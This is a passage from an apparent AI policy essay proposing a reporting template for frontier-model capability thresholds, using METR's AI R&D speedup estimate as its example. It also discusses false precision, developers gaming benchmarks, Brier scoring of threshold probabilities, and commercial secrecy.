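| Tier | The tier, and whether the evidence establishes it or only fails to rule it out | Upper tier, as a precaution; crossing not established |
| Estimate | The number, what it measures and the baseline | 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, on AECI |
| Interval | The statistical range, and the range across reasonable methods | 1.5 to 2.8; 1.1 to 2.9 across methods |
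| Distance to the next threshold | The gap in the measure's own units and in standard deviations | 0.1, or 0.3 standard deviations |
| Chance of having crossed it | A range across reasonable assumptions | Roughly 35 to 55%, and as low as 10% on a skeptical reading |
| Date | When the evidence ends and when the developer published it | October 2026; November 5, 2026 |

The distance row uses Merton's approach of measuring the gap to a threshold in standard deviations, which lets readers compare thresholds that use different units. The company with assets of 160 was 2.55 standard deviations from default, while METR's estimate is about a third of a standard deviation from the cutoff.

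Some thresholds have no natural scale. For biology, a developer could estimate the chance that a properly designed trial would find the model past the threshold, and report the range of estimates from its own staff and outside experts. It should leave the distance row blank if the only number available is a score on a test that is weakly related to the danger.

### False precision, gaming and secrecy

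A figure such as 37 percent looks more exact than the evidence allows. A developer can round the figure, show how it changes with the assumptions, and avoid making a safeguard depend on its last digit. A bare tier can also mislead, since "below 2" suggests more confidence than there was in Anthropic's private report. Numbers also make mistakes easier to see. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which looks too low beside METR's estimate. If Greenblatt had written only that some acceleration was likely, nobody could have learned much from the comparison.

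The harder objection is that developers can game an index by tuning models to its benchmarks. If a law limited perplexity, developers would have a reason to shift effort to the later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. Publishing two unlike measures makes gaming harder, as does having outsiders run some of the tests. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from tests of AI agents, offers a partial check. Across 74 models, the ranking from its data had a correlation of 0.84 with the Epoch index's ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But modest inflation of scores can leave a ranking intact. At the recent AECI trend of about 29 points a year, which dprkay cites, three extra points would equal more than five weeks of progress.

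A scoring rule can discourage developers from understating the chance of having crossed a threshold. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what turns out to be true, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A developer that believes the chance is 40 percent and says so expects a score of

0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

If the developer reports 10 percent instead, its expected score worsens to 0.33. Scoring works only if later evidence settles whether the model had crossed the threshold, and a developer may still prefer a reassuring number now to a good score next year. Scoring would at least build a public record that a regulator could consult before trusting the developer's next estimate.

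Publishing estimates can reveal commercial secrets. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic redacted material to avoid helping competitors, yet it allowed METR to publish the estimate of 1.9 and its interval. The template covers results like these, but not the training methods behind them.

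A developer that considers even its latest score too revealing could publish the distance to the threshold and the chance that the model has crossed it, and give the score to an outside evaluator to release after a fixed delay. It could also report progress relative to one of its own older models. Mowshowitz thinks scores that can't yet be compared between companies would be acceptable at first, because how each company's models change over time matters most.
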